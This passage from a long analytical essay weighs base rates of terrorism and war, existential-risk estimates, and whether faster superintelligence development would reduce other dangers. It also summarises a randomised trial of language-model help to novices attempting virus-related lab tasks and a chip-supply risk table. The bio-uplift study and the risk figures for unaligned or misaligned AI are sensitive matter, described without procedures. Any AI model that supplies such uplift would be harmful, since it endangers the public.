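One of their curves was a power law, in which the probability that an attack kills x people is proportional to x^(−α). With their estimate of α = 2.4, attacks that kill at least a thousand people are about 25 times rarer than attacks that kill at least a hundred. Two other curves, the log-normal and the stretched exponential, fitted about equally well but gave lower odds of a very large attack. The table shows the results, including forecasts for 2012–2021 at three assumed frequencies of deadly attacks.

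| Curve | Chance of at least one such attack, 1968–2007 | 2012–2021, 400 attacks a year | 2012–2021, 2,000 a year | 2012–2021, 10,000 a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | 30% | 12% | 46% | 94% |
| Stretched exponential | 19% | 7% | 31% | 82% |
| Log-normal | 11% | 4% | 19% | 64% |

Estimating where the power law begins from the data as well raised the historical chance to 35%, with a 90% confidence interval from 18% to 67%. A chance of 11% to 35% over forty years is roughly 0.3% to 1.1% a year. September 11 was therefore unusual but not wildly improbable, and using only data from before the attacks gave similar results. A statistician in August 2001 could have expected such an event at some point, and would have had little reason to conclude afterwards that the world had changed.

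The forecasts depend heavily on how often ordinary deadly attacks occur. The number of these attacks rose from 180 in 1999 to 3,555 in 2006, largely because of the conflicts in Iraq and Afghanistan. The wars that followed September 11 may therefore have changed the danger by more than the attacks themselves should have changed estimates of it.

Cui, Rohe and Zhang (2013), in *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"*, were wary of these conclusions. They objected that the method treats every attack as an independent draw from a distribution that is the same everywhere and never changes. They also tested it on artificial data for which they knew the true probability. In four of their six tests, the 90% confidence intervals contained that probability about as often as they should, but in the other two they did so only 64% and 71% of the time.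 In one of those two tests, the method tended to overestimate the probability of very large attacks.

Clauset and Woodard (2013), in their *Rejoinder*, defended the power law as the only candidate curve with a published mechanism that could produce it. They also argued that a simple curve is less likely to fit chance patterns in the data, but accepted that statisticians have no settled way to choose between curves that give conflicting answers. The criticism makes both ends of the 11% to 35% range less certain. If the true chance was well below 11%, the attacks were more surprising than Clauset and Woodard thought, and people had more to learn from them.

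### Vivid events and base rates

After a spectacular attack, people are prone to two errors in judging the danger. They tend to judge how common such attacks are by how easily they can recall examples (the availability heuristic), and to react to how terrible another attack would be while paying little attention to how likely it is (probability neglect).

In *Terrorism Is Not Effective*, Gwern calls September 11 a clear example of availability bias. He guesses that even the best-informed Western citizen could name perhaps twenty other attacks, although one database lists more than 19,000 between 1968 and 2004, only 35% of which injured anybody. He also thinks later history shows that September 11 was a fluke. That goes too far if Clauset and Woodard are even roughly right, because an attack can be too rare to expect soon and still fit the overall pattern of terrorist attacks.

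On 12 September 2001, Hal Finney tried to correct for these errors on the Extropians list. In *Terrorism and fear* (Finney, 2001), he pointed out that more than 6,000 people die every day in the United States. He reckoned that an attack like the one on the World Trade Center would have to happen at least every couple of weeks to affect overall death rates significantly. Even if one came every month, most people could more than make up for the added risk by exercising or dieting. He urged readers to control their fear, because the attackers' success depended on that fear.

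Finney's arithmetic is correct. Twelve attacks a year with three thousand deaths each would have raised American mortality by less than 2%. But he was writing about the risk to an average American's life, which is a poor guide to the risk of a catastrophe far larger than any on record. So a person can rightly stop worrying about hijackers and still worry about an engineered disease that has never killed anyone.

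Writers who warn of a new wave of terrorism can make the same mistakes. The Cato Institute's *A Minuscule Possibility* criticizes one such warning for leaving out the base rate. It also argues that the American terrorist watchlist, which has grown to 1.8 million names, is a poor measure of risk because the standards for inclusion are lax.

### Has large-scale war become less likely since 1945?

The disagreement about the base rate is more serious for wars. No war since 1945 has approached the Second World War in size, and some scholars see this "long peace" as proof that the world has become safer. If they are right, a new great-power war would overturn a well-founded belief, so it should change our estimate of danger more than it would if the peace was partly luck, in which case we should have been expecting such a war all along.

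*Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2018) and *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) compare the long peace with what chance alone would produce. The data cover 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. Clauset counted a war as large if it was in the deadliest quarter, with at least 26,625 battle deaths. Ten large wars began between 1914 and 1939, one every 2.7 years, but only five began between 1940 and 2003, one every 12.8 years.

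Clauset then simulated histories in which the odds of a war reaching a given size never change. He kept each war's actual starting date and drew its size at random from the whole record. About 62% of these histories contained a stretch at least as peaceful as the one after 1940, and about 11% contained one at least as violent as 1914–1939. On these assumptions, any given century has a 43% chance of at least one war with as many battle deaths as the Second World War.

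He also calculated that the postwar pattern would have to last about another hundred years before statisticians could confidently distinguish it from luck. In an interview for Nautilus' *Why Our Postwar Long Peace Is Fragile*, he put the figure at 100 to 140 years, and said a model that also included where wars were fought, by whom and why might shorten it.

Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2019), in *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths*, reached a different conclusion. They searched two war datasets for changes in the pattern of deaths, without choosing dates in advance. No single method worked reliably on artificial data of this kind, so they put most trust in changes that two methods agreed on. They found changes around 1910 and 1950, on either side of the world wars, and others around the 1830s and in 1994. They found no change in wars between non-state groups, which is some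 reassurance that the methods don't find changes everywhere.

Other statisticians also favour a change around the middle of the century. *Combining Information Across Diverse Sources* (2026) reports that Cunen, Hjort and Nygård used the same 95 wars as Clauset. They placed the most likely break in 1950, at the Korean War, but considered 1939 and 1965 serious candidates too.

These results conflict less than they seem to. Clauset showed that the long peace would be unsurprising if nothing had changed. He accepts that this doesn't rule out a real change, though he thinks a dramatic one is unlikely. Fagan and colleagues included civil wars and other conflicts, which gave them more data but meant they were answering a different question.

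We can learn little from two centuries of war about how dangerous the world is, and this is the important fact for someone deciding about AI. In Clauset's data, a new war between states begins every 1.9 years on average, and half of these wars kill fewer than 7,900 soldiers. One more such war is therefore almost no evidence that the world has become more dangerous. Anyone who accepts the 43% figure already thinks the danger is grave, so even a very large war should surprise them less than it would surprise someone who expects lasting peace.

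### From more attacks to the end of humanity

Several steps separate "attacks are more frequent" from "existential catastrophe is more likely", and they get weaker as they go on.

More attacks probably mean more very deadly attacks. Clauset and Woodard found that the share of deadly attacks that killed at least ten people stayed at around 8% while the yearly number of deadly attacks rose twentyfold. But car bombings in a civil war may do little to raise the odds of an elaborate plot on another continent.

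A bombing is much weaker evidence of a future attack that could kill millions than of more bombings. A group that becomes skilled at bombing does not learn how to engineer a disease, and attacks with chemical or biological weapons have been rare at every size. Cheaper and more accessible biotechnology could make such an attack more likely even while ordinary terrorism declined.

Rose Hadshar (2022), in *How big are risks from non-state actors?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, separates the number of people who will be able to kill everyone from the number who will be willing. She leaves ability aside and collects base rates of terrorism for 2010–2019 as one piece of evidence about willingness. Each year there was roughly one attack for every 700,000 people in the world, and one for every three million in Western countries. With eight billion people alive, the worldwide rate implies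 more than 11,000 attacks a year, so one more attack should barely change an estimate of the rate.

Most of those attacks killed nobody. Hadshar observes that groups such as al-Qaeda and the IRA have political goals they could not achieve if everyone were dead, and that attacks meant to kill everyone must be far rarer than terrorism in general. One exception, the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo, tried to obtain biological and nuclear weapons to hasten an apocalypse, but its 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway killed thirteen people. Hadshar doesn't find her figures reassuring, because even a very small fraction of eight billion people can be a dangerous number.

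Finally, an attack that killed millions would have to prevent humanity from ever recovering. To illustrate how these steps multiply, using invented numbers, suppose the yearly chance of a terrorist attack that kills a million people is 0.1%, and that one such attack in a thousand would lead to an existential catastrophe. Terrorism then contributes one in a million to the yearly background hazard. If the danger from terrorism doubled, the best launch date in the earlier worked example, with a hazard of 0.1% a year, would come about four days sooner.

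The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Determining the True Extent of Terrorism's Existential Threat* describes three ways terrorists could contribute to an existential catastrophe: building a superweapon, obstructing measures against some other existential risk, or doing so much damage that governments fail to deal with such risks. Each requires rare circumstances to coincide. The last two are indirect, but they still deserve attention because they don't require any terrorist to want to end humanity or to have the means to do it.

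### Can past deaths tell us about extinction?

Some writers have tried to skip these steps and estimate the chance of extinction directly from records of past deaths. Vasco Grilo (2024), in *Can a conflict cause human extinction?*, recalls fitting 111 types of curve to historical deaths from terrorist attacks and from wars, measured as fractions of the world's population. His estimate of the yearly probability of extinction was astronomically low in both cases.

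In *Can a war cause human extinction?*, Grilo estimated the chance of a war causing human extinction at 6.36 × 10⁻¹⁴ a year, or about one in 16 trillion. He took the median of 111 results so that a few high ones would not dominate. A power law fitted to the same data gave 0.0122% a year, nearly two billion times as much. The two curves are similar for past wars but differ in what they imply about wars larger than any that has happened. The mean would have been far higher than the median because of the power law and similar curves.

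Stephen Clare conceded that his earlier published estimate of 0.0124% a year was probably too high, but thought that Grilo had overcorrected. He argued that weapons and globalisation have changed how large a war can become, so nineteenth-century wars are a doubtful guide. He also distrusted any starting estimate so small that a war in Ukraine, a growing stock of more than 12,000 nuclear warheads and advances in biotechnology would barely change it. Grilo replied that the tiny number was a prior drawn from history and not his best guess about the present. He also pointed out that a power law must stop holding at some point, because it gives a positive probability to the deaths of 80 billion people, more than are alive.

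Clare's objection is the stronger one for judging new dangers. Records of conventional war contain almost no information about an unlimited nuclear exchange, and records of bombings contain none about an engineered pandemic. As ÓhÉigeartaigh notes in *Extinction of the human species*, extinction would require events that have been very rare or have never happened, so any estimate is deeply uncertain. That uncertainty doesn't justify adopting the power law's estimate, and another car bombing or small war doesn't help determine which curve is right.

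### Events that should change a great deal

One event can justify a large revision when the danger could be either low or much higher and the event is strong evidence of which. The gamma calculation can understate this revision because it spreads our uncertainty smoothly over many possible rates. The first use of nuclear weapons since 1945 or the first attack with an engineered contagious disease would be such an event.

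Suppose someone is 90% sure that a taboo against using a certain weapon is holding. If it is, they expect one use every 200 years. If it has lost its force, they expect one every ten years. Their overall estimate is 1.45% a year. If an attacker then uses the weapon within a year, the probability that the taboo has failed rises from 10% to 67%, and the estimate rises to 6.9% a year. These numbers are invented, but they show that a single event can reasonably make a danger look nearly five times as great.

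A first use could also add to the danger by showing other governments that they can use the weapon and survive. It might instead frighten them into restraint, especially if it ended badly for the attacker. We can't know in advance which would happen, so a revised estimate would have to allow for both.

A war between nuclear powers would justify a large revision to the estimate of danger even before anyone used a nuclear weapon. Clauset, Walter and colleagues (2025) tracked yearly battle deaths in conflicts from 1946 to 2008 in *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*. They found that the largest wars mostly became large because the fighting intensified, and that a war could become ten or even a hundred times deadlier within a year. Very large civil wars tended to calm down, but the risk of further escalation persisted in wars between states. This contrast is less certain than the finding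 about civil wars because the data include yearly changes from only 18 wars between states. It still suggests that a limited war between major powers should worry us more than its early casualty figures alone would.

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the forecasting platform Metaculus asked a team of its professional forecasters about the risk of nuclear war. Metaculus' *Russia-Ukraine Conflict* reports that they put the chance of a full-scale nuclear war beginning that year at 0.35%, which they considered similar to the yearly risk during the Cold War.

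Estimates over a longer period are similar in magnitude. In a survey reported in an article on the website of Harvard's Belfer Center, nuclear experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate geopolitical predictions) estimated the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least ten million people by 2045. The median expert answered 5%, or about 0.25% a year, and the median superforecaster answered 1%. The two groups differ by a factor of five before anything new has happened, about as much as the broken taboo changed the estimate in the example above.

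In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord gave a much lower estimate of the risk of existential catastrophe from nuclear war, about one in a thousand over the next century, or 0.001% a year. If breaking the nuclear taboo permanently made that risk five times as great, the best launch date in the worked example would come about five months sooner. If the starting estimate were one in a hundred over the century, the same increase would bring the launch forward by more than three years. The case for hurrying after a nuclear attack therefore depends more on how likely a nuclear war is to permanently destroy humanity's prospects than on how shocking the attack was, and we might learn little about that likelihood from the attack.

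## Whether advanced AI would reduce the other dangers

The first nuclear attack since 1945 might justify a much higher estimate of the background hazard, but that would favour launching superintelligence earlier only if superintelligence reduced the hazard. Superintelligence might remove only part of it, and if the rest continues whatever the launch date, only the part removed is a reason to hurry. In the earlier worked example, a hazard of 1% a year made year 8 the best launch date. If superintelligence removed only half of that hazard, the best date would be year 14, and if it removed only a fifth, the best date would be year 23.

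### What advanced AI could protect against

Engineered disease is the clearest example of a danger that advanced AI could reduce. If infections double every four days, an outbreak caught 20 days earlier is 32 times smaller, so early detection could keep a local emergency from becoming a national one. AI could search wastewater for unfamiliar genetic material and suggest vaccine designs soon after an alarm. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also list easy detection of new diseases, vaccines and quarantines among the things that can make an advanced society safer.

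AI that finds flaws in software lets the owners repair them before attackers exploit them. AI could also help verify treaties. Governments refuse some arms limits because they can't tell whether a rival is cheating, and a system that compared satellite images, shipping records and sensor readings might make a weapons programme much harder to hide.

McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, argues that an aligned superintelligence, one that pursues the goals people intend, would by definition not be a danger itself and would be powerful enough to eliminate all the others. For example, it could deflect asteroids, or settle space so that civilisation would survive if Earth were ruined. He thinks it would probably also help humanity get safely through the arrival of other risky technologies, such as synthetic biology and advanced nanotechnology.

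Much of the case that advanced AI would reduce the other dangers follows from the definitions. But a system that faithfully obeys its owner might serve a government that wants to dominate its neighbours. McAleese himself thinks that ending the danger from cheap biological weapons could require universal surveillance or much better global coordination. Superintelligence might make either possible, but people would still have to accept it or be forced to.

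### McAleese's comparison of the risks

McAleese asks whether getting superintelligence sooner or getting it later would make total existential risk lower. He separates natural from man-made dangers, and state risks from step risks. Most of his figures come from Ord's *The Precipice*.

| Source of existential risk | Type, according to McAleese | Estimated risk this century |
|---|---|---|
| All natural causes | State | 1 in 10,000 |
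| Natural pandemics | State | 1 in 10,000 |
| Nuclear war | State | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | State | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | State | 1 in 1,000 |
| Engineered pandemics | Step | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen man-made dangers | Step | 1 in 30 |
| Other man-made dangers | Step | 1 in 50 |
| Unaligned AI | Step | 1 in 10 |

McAleese also cites two expert surveys on AI, one with an average estimate of 18% for an existential catastrophe and the other with a median of 5% for an extremely bad outcome. Ord's 10% estimate already accounts for serious efforts at prevention, so McAleese guesses that a superintelligence launched in 2022 would have carried a risk of about 50%. He also guesses that each year of alignment research lowers this risk by one percentage point.

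The state risks in the table come to about 0.003% a year, about 1/300 of the yearly gain from alignment research. If they were the only other dangers, McAleese thinks humanity could delay superintelligence for a thousand years without much harm. That delay would still add about 3% to the total risk. These estimates don't support hurrying because of nuclear war or asteroids.

The man-made step risks are much larger, totalling about 8% over the century, which is close to Ord's figure for AI. McAleese regards them as the best argument for speed. If superintelligence came first, humanity might face one dangerous transition instead of several. He concludes that delay tends to lower total risk when the risk from AI is high relative to the other risks combined, and that acceleration might lower it when the others are larger or growing.

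That conclusion compares totals for a whole century, but the decision depends on the effect of waiting one more year. Elsewhere in the paper, McAleese correctly says that AI should arrive sooner if each year without it adds more than about 1% to the other risks. His 8%, spread evenly over the century, adds less than 0.1% a year. On his own guesses, hurrying would make sense only if the other dangers were more than ten times as large or were concentrated in the next few years.

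His classification could also mislead. A new way of engineering diseases may begin as a step risk, but once many people can use it, the danger continues year after year. Counting engineered pandemics as a state risk raises the yearly state risk from about 0.003% to about 0.04%, which is a large increase but still small compared with one percentage point.

The argument therefore depends mostly on the one-point guess, which has no data behind it. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, points out that nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides, and shows how much depends on the answer. In Gan's scenario, a leading company must keep its monthly risk of catastrophe below about 1% and reach each level of capability no more than a year late. The inputs come from judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose worked example gives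 a 75% chance of catastrophe if development runs at full speed.

To meet the risk limit, safety research must reduce the danger from the final system by a factor of 57, compared with having no protection. At the assumed productivity, this takes at least 17 months, even if the company devotes all its computing power to safety. The company has 30 months, so it might be able to keep both promises. If safety research were only half as productive, 30 months would not be enough under any plan. McAleese's comparison is subject to the same uncertainty, but on his figures delay would remain the better choice unless safety research were less than a tenth as productive as he guesses.

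### Changing the order in which technologies arrive

McAleese calls the attempt to build superintelligence before other dangerous technologies a reordering strategy. Yudkowsky's race to build it before nanotechnology was an example. The weakness of this strategy is that building superintelligence sooner leaves less time for alignment research, which may reduce safety more than the reordering improves it.

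Differential technological development is a way to change the order without giving up that time. Bostrom proposes slowing technologies that raise existential risk and speeding up those that reduce it, especially those that protect against nature or other technologies. A funder might support vaccines and disease surveillance while a regulator restricts the techniques that make diseases more dangerous. A company could spend more on controlling its AI systems and less on making them stronger. Developing a safer substitute could also make people lose interest in a dangerous technology without a ban.

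*Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) suggests that the idea could guide government research budgets, regulation, philanthropy and corporate research, with particular promise for synthetic biology and AI. One passage in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) makes a milder proposal, which is to direct effort towards goals other than faster science, without a programme to slow science down. It adds that if transformative AI could come soon, even several years of this could be quite valuable.

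People applying the principle have to predict which technologies will turn out to be protective, and they need enough influence to change when they arrive. A government may also fear, as Yudkowsky did with nanotechnology, that restraint in AI or biological research would only help someone worse. McAleese accepts that the necessary coordination may be hard to achieve, and harder still if relations between the great powers break down. Differential development is therefore more valuable in a more dangerous world, but also more difficult. In a crisis, funding protective technologies is easier than slowing dangerous ones because it needs much less agreement.

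### Whether growth makes the world safer

A more general argument for speed comes from economics. In "Existential Risk and Growth", Trammell and Aschenbrenner begin with a world in which the yearly risk of catastrophe depends only on the level of technology. Faster progress shortens the time humanity spends at each level. If the risk eventually falls towards zero quickly enough as technology advances, faster progress raises the chance of long-term survival. If it doesn't, catastrophe is certain at any speed. Permanent stagnation would also make catastrophe certain, since the yearly risk would never go away.

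This simple model gives no reason to expect safety to arrive. Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore add people who can give up consumption to reduce the danger. They write the hazard as

δ = δ̄ × A^α × x^β,

where A is the level of technology, x is the share of possible consumption that society allows itself, and δ̄ sets the overall scale. Better technology raises the hazard directly, but lowering x reduces it. The condition β > α means that a growing society could keep its consumption steady, put all its new wealth into safety and see the hazard fall.

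Whether society wants to do so depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use γ = 1.5, a central estimate from macroeconomics. At that value, doubling a person's consumption makes another dollar worth about a third as much to them. Meanwhile, being alive to enjoy that wealth becomes more valuable. Richer people therefore give up more for safety, and the hazard first rises and then falls. Economists call this pattern a Kuznets curve and have found a similar one in models of pollution. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, humanity has some chance of surviving indefinitely only if γ is greater than 1.

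In one simulation, the risk of catastrophe is 0.1% a year today and starts falling about 25 years from now, and humanity has a 65% chance of long-term survival. A sudden leap of ten years in technology raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. This gain is small enough that an additional catastrophe risk of just over 1% from the project that produced the leap would cancel it.

Superintelligence might do much more than save ten years. If it ended all remaining danger at once, and the only choice were to launch it today or never, the 65% baseline would justify a launch risk of up to 35%. But developers can also wait and make the launch safer, so a risk below 35% doesn't by itself justify launching today.

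The main result applies to a balanced acceleration of all technology, and it is of little use for judging the effect of speeding up AI alone. In an example from Trammell and Aschenbrenner, protective measures improve on a fixed schedule while dangerous technology accelerates. The chance of survival then falls to zero, though it was above zero on the slower path. AI could follow this pattern if capability work sped up and safety work didn't. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also write that supporting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may well do more good than speeding or slowing all research.

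Their model of transition risk is a closer match for the launch of superintelligence. It makes the yearly hazard proportional to the speed of development raised to a power ζ. At ζ = 1, developing twice as fast doubles the yearly hazard but halves the number of years, so the total risk stays the same. If society doesn't respond to the danger, faster development lowers total risk when ζ is below 1 and raises it when ζ is above 1.

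A good policy response raises that limit to 1 + β/(γ − 1), which is 5 with the numbers in the paper's simulation. The danger would then have to grow very steeply before going faster did harm. This would strongly support speed, but it depends on safety measures that can cover many new technologies at once. Wastewater monitoring can do this, but the protective equipment in each laboratory cannot. AI safety probably includes both kinds of measure, because an alignment method may carry over to the next system but developers have to test each new system.

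The model also assumes that governments choose sensibly between consumption and safety, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that bad enough policy could reverse the result. In a 2019 forum discussion of an earlier draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, one commenter objected that a state may spend on dangerous technology because it fears conquest, however rich it becomes. This objection is most serious after an attack or during a war, when states fear conquest most.

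In the abstract of the December 2025 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner still favour growth, writing that the growth rate with the least risk is typically positive and may easily be high. A passage from that version, quoted in 2PM's business blog post *Strategy* (2026), adds that transition risk can put a finite limit on the safest rate. The post's conclusion that speed is the only way to shorten exposure omits this limit. The Faster, please! newsletter article *AI acceleration* similarly presents the 2024 version as a case for faster AI, but it also mentions a more cautious model by the economist Chad Jones. In that model, even infinite wealth might not justify a risk of extinction, though longer lives could justify more risk than money would.

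### Danger on the way to safety

Even if superintelligence eventually made the world safe, earlier AI could make attacks easier. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI able to replace human researchers would probably compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade. New biological weapons and swarms of armed drones could appear during those years, in some cases before anyone had an aligned superintelligence to counter them.

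To show how faster progress would affect human decisions, the paper describes the history of 1925–2025 running ten times faster. In that scenario, the United States drops the first atomic bomb three months after the Manhattan Project begins, and the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours. Machines could speed up research, but legislatures and negotiations would still move at human speed. AI advisers might help, although people would need time to decide whether to trust them.

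The same paper predicts that progress would also be uneven, with the fastest gains in fields that rely on reasoning or simulation, including computational biology, and slower gains where researchers need lengthy experiments, as in drug development. This could favour attackers for a time, because defenders have to make sure a vaccine is safe and effective, then manufacture it and deliver it to millions of people, while attackers don't need safety trials.

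*Technology Speed Limits* (2026), an economic theory paper, describes how its model could include the development of protections against a harmful technology, such as vaccines, safety methods or new laws. In that version, the technology becomes safe at some rate, which falls as the technology spreads. Slower deployment would then give people more time to develop protections and also make that work easier.

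Gan adds that AI systems already in use create a state risk of their own, since a misaligned system has another chance to do harm each month. Slowing development without improving safety prolongs this exposure and leaves the step risk of each advance unchanged.

Preparation could also shorten the transition. If vaccine factories, repaired software and emergency plans can cut two years of heightened danger to one, that is a reason to have them ready before the transition begins.

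### What the evidence on biology shows

Hadshar distinguished people who can cause a catastrophe from people who want to, and AI could enlarge the first group without changing the second. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial of how much AI helps beginners in a real laboratory, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave 76 of them access to the internet. The other 77 could use the internet and the leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

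From June to August 2025, participants had up to 39 four-hour sessions to work on five tasks. Together these tasks resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence, although the study used a virus that isn't known to cause disease. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The people judging the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

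The main measure was whether participants completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) did so, a difference that was not statistically significant. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, which narrowly missed significance.

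This null result is weaker evidence of safety than it appears. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. In an unplanned analysis that pooled all five tasks, they estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both no benefit and more than a doubling.

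Participants with AI also tended to get further before they failed, and more of them completed 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. But the models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences or materials. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, which suggests that watching someone handle cells helped beginners more than reading advice about it.

The trial measured only what beginners could do with the models of mid-2025, and developers have since released much stronger ones. The participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into one project, all of which would make a real attack harder. But a trained biologist could get more help from AI than a beginner, by recognising bad advice and asking better questions. Hong and colleagues cite demonstrations in which AI did speed up the work of trained researchers.

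That contrast somewhat supports the hope that AI will help defenders. Vaccine developers have trained staff, equipment and permission to work openly, so they may gain more from the same model than a beginner working in secret. This advantage isn't guaranteed, because a skilled attacker would gain too, and one successful attack could outweigh many useful experiments.

The bottleneck in computer security is installing repairs. A tool that finds a software flaw can help the owner repair it or an intruder exploit it, and neither needs a laboratory. The defender has to install the repair on every vulnerable machine, because an attacker needs only one that was missed. A developer can favor defenders by giving them access to the tool first, but hospitals and power stations that can't update old equipment quickly will benefit less.

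### Which AI progress the premise supports

The premise that AI reduces other dangers most clearly supports work on protective tools that people can use now. For example, a system that recognises unfamiliar pathogens in wastewater does not require superintelligence and is useful as soon as a health agency can act on its alarms. Some protective tools need more care, because a program that helps design vaccines might also help someone design a disease that evades them. Developers can restrict access to the designs and still share pathogen alarms widely.

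Such tools also weaken the case for rushing to build superintelligence, because they make it less dangerous to wait. A government that responds to a biological attack by improving disease surveillance gains time to make superintelligence safer.

The premise gives less support to making general AI systems more powerful. Stronger general models would improve many defences, and some defences may be impossible without them. But they would also improve attackers' tools and bring the step risk of superintelligence closer. Anyone who wants faster capability work for the sake of defence therefore has to show that weak models are limiting the defence. If the obstacle is a shortage of vaccine factories or of staff to repair old software, a more powerful model will do little until that shortage ends.

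Superintelligence could eventually remove more danger than any of these tools if it is aligned and the people who control it use it for that purpose. Safety work makes alignment more likely, and an earlier launch leaves less time for that work. By McAleese's figures, the dangers that superintelligence would remove are too small to justify giving up that time.

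## What a war would do to AI research

Safety work and capability work both need skilled people, money, electricity and compute (AI chips and the data centres that run them). A war can cut off any of these. In September 2001, Spike Jones regretted the loss of brains in the attacks more than the loss of buildings, while Peter McCluskey doubted that most wars reduce economic activity much. Economists have since tested versions of both ideas by studying scientists of the two world wars.

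### What German universities lost

It is usually hard to tell whether people or facilities matter more to research, because successful departments attract both. Waldinger (2016), in *Bombs, brains, and science*, avoided this problem by studying two shocks that hit universities for reasons unrelated to the quality of their research. The Nazi government dismissed Jewish and politically unwelcome scientists, and Allied bombs later destroyed university buildings.

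Losing 10% of its scientists reduced a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations (a measure of how widely output normally varied), and the reduction lasted. Losing 10% of its facilities initially reduced output by a quarter as much, 0.05 standard deviations, and output recovered as the universities rebuilt.

*War and Science in Ukraine* (Ganguli and Waldinger, 2023) reports that wartime bombing was still reducing the output of German and Austrian universities by about 5% in 1950. Most of that effect had gone by 1961, and by 1970 the bombed universities were doing slightly better than the others, probably because they had rebuilt with newer equipment. Universities that had lost more Jewish scientists didn't recover for at least half a century. Senior scientists are harder to replace than buildings because they also train students and attract colleagues. Doctoral students in departments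 that lost leading mathematicians went on to have worse careers.

The first year of the war in Ukraine fits the same pattern. The number of papers by Ukrainian scientists fell by about 10% between 2021 and 2022. The fighting had damaged 22 of the top 100 universities, but output fell no faster there than at the undamaged ones. This is much weaker evidence than the German case. Papers appear long after the research is done, so a laboratory that burned down in mid-2022 would hardly affect that year's count. No one knows how many scientists left, either. Ganguli and Waldinger found that 5.4% of 535 leading scientists had published from a foreign institution, while other researchers estimated from a survey that 18.9% of scientists had emigrated.

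### Research cut off from the other side

A war can also harm research by cutting scientists off from one another, even if they survive and keep their jobs. In *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018) studied this effect after 1914, when the First World War split scientists into an Allied camp and a Central camp led by Germany. Foreign journals arrived very late, conferences admitted only one side, and Allied scientists kept boycotting their German and Austrian colleagues after the war.

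Scientists' citations to recent work from the other camp fell by about 85% relative to their citations to work done at home. Citations to the other camp's prewar work showed no such drop. Scientists apparently didn't know about the new research. If they had been refusing on principle to cite an enemy, they would have stopped citing the older papers too.

Iaria and his co-authors then compared fields that had depended on the best foreign research, such as American biochemistry, with fields that had depended on the best research at home, such as American biology. After 1914, the biochemists' yearly output of papers in leading journals fell by about 30% relative to the biologists'. Output fell at least twice as much for scientists who had relied on the top 1% of papers as for those who had relied on the top 3% or 5%, and it fell most for the most productive scientists. Deaths don't explain the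 result, since more than 6,500 obituaries showed no sign that the scientists who depended on foreign work had died in greater numbers.

A war could slow AI research even if it destroyed nothing, though probably by less than war slowed biochemistry. A government can delay a parcel of journals for months, but it has more trouble stopping a digital file. The largest AI companies also already keep many of their methods secret, so there is less open exchange for a war to interrupt. War disrupts collaboration more easily than it disrupts access to papers. The share of Ukrainian scientists' foreign co-authorships that were with Russian scientists fell by more than 40% between 2021 and 2022.

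### Do people matter more than machines in AI?

Waldinger's finding about buildings doesn't extend to every kind of equipment. *The Returns to Physical Capital in Knowledge Production* (Baruffaldi and Gaessler, 2026) studies about a hundred fires, floods, crimes and other incidents that destroyed laboratory property in Europe and North America without killing or injuring anyone. It matches 244 heads of affected laboratories with 244 similar scientists elsewhere. The affected scientists published 16% fewer papers on average, and their output showed no sign of recovering 20 years later.

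The harm to scientists' work depended on what they had lost. Those who lost only generic equipment, which they could buy again, suffered for two years at most, but those who lost specialised equipment or material, which they had made themselves, suffered lasting harm. A 2002 fire at the University of California, Santa Cruz, destroyed one scientist's genetic strains, which had taken 14 years to develop. Scientists in older laboratories tended to recover even from losses of this kind, often by moving to new topics. Baruffaldi and Gaessler think their results agree with Waldinger's, because a university department can renovate or hire someone new when one of its members never recovers.

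Chips are generic equipment for an AI company, which can rent or buy capacity elsewhere if it loses a data centre. Its specialised capital is its trained models, code and data, which it can copy to another continent in advance. A company that has done so is in a better position than the biologist in Santa Cruz. Waldinger's rule probably applies to it, so losing its leading researchers would hurt it for longer than losing a building.

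The rule that people matter more than buildings is much less reassuring for the world as a whole. A company can buy new chips only if someone still makes them, and a war could destroy the few factories that make the most advanced ones. These factories also depend on the engineers who know how to run them. The rule may therefore still hold, but the people who matter most would be manufacturing engineers in Taiwan rather than AI researchers in California.

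### The Iran war and the supply of chips

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran at the end of February 2026, and most shipping stopped through the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf. On 10 April, the research institute Epoch AI published *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026), which analyses what would happen to AI if the strait stayed closed for many more months. It concentrates on compute because its author judged the war much less likely to disrupt the supply of labour and data. The author knows the economics of compute but claims no expertise in war, oil or gas, and calls the conclusions tentative. The table gives the ratings.

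| What AI depends on | How a long war could disrupt it | Risk of disruption | Importance to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip factories in Asia | Energy, helium | Low | Critically high |
| Data centres in the US | Energy | Low | High |
| Data centres in Europe and in Asia outside the Gulf | Energy | Medium | Medium |
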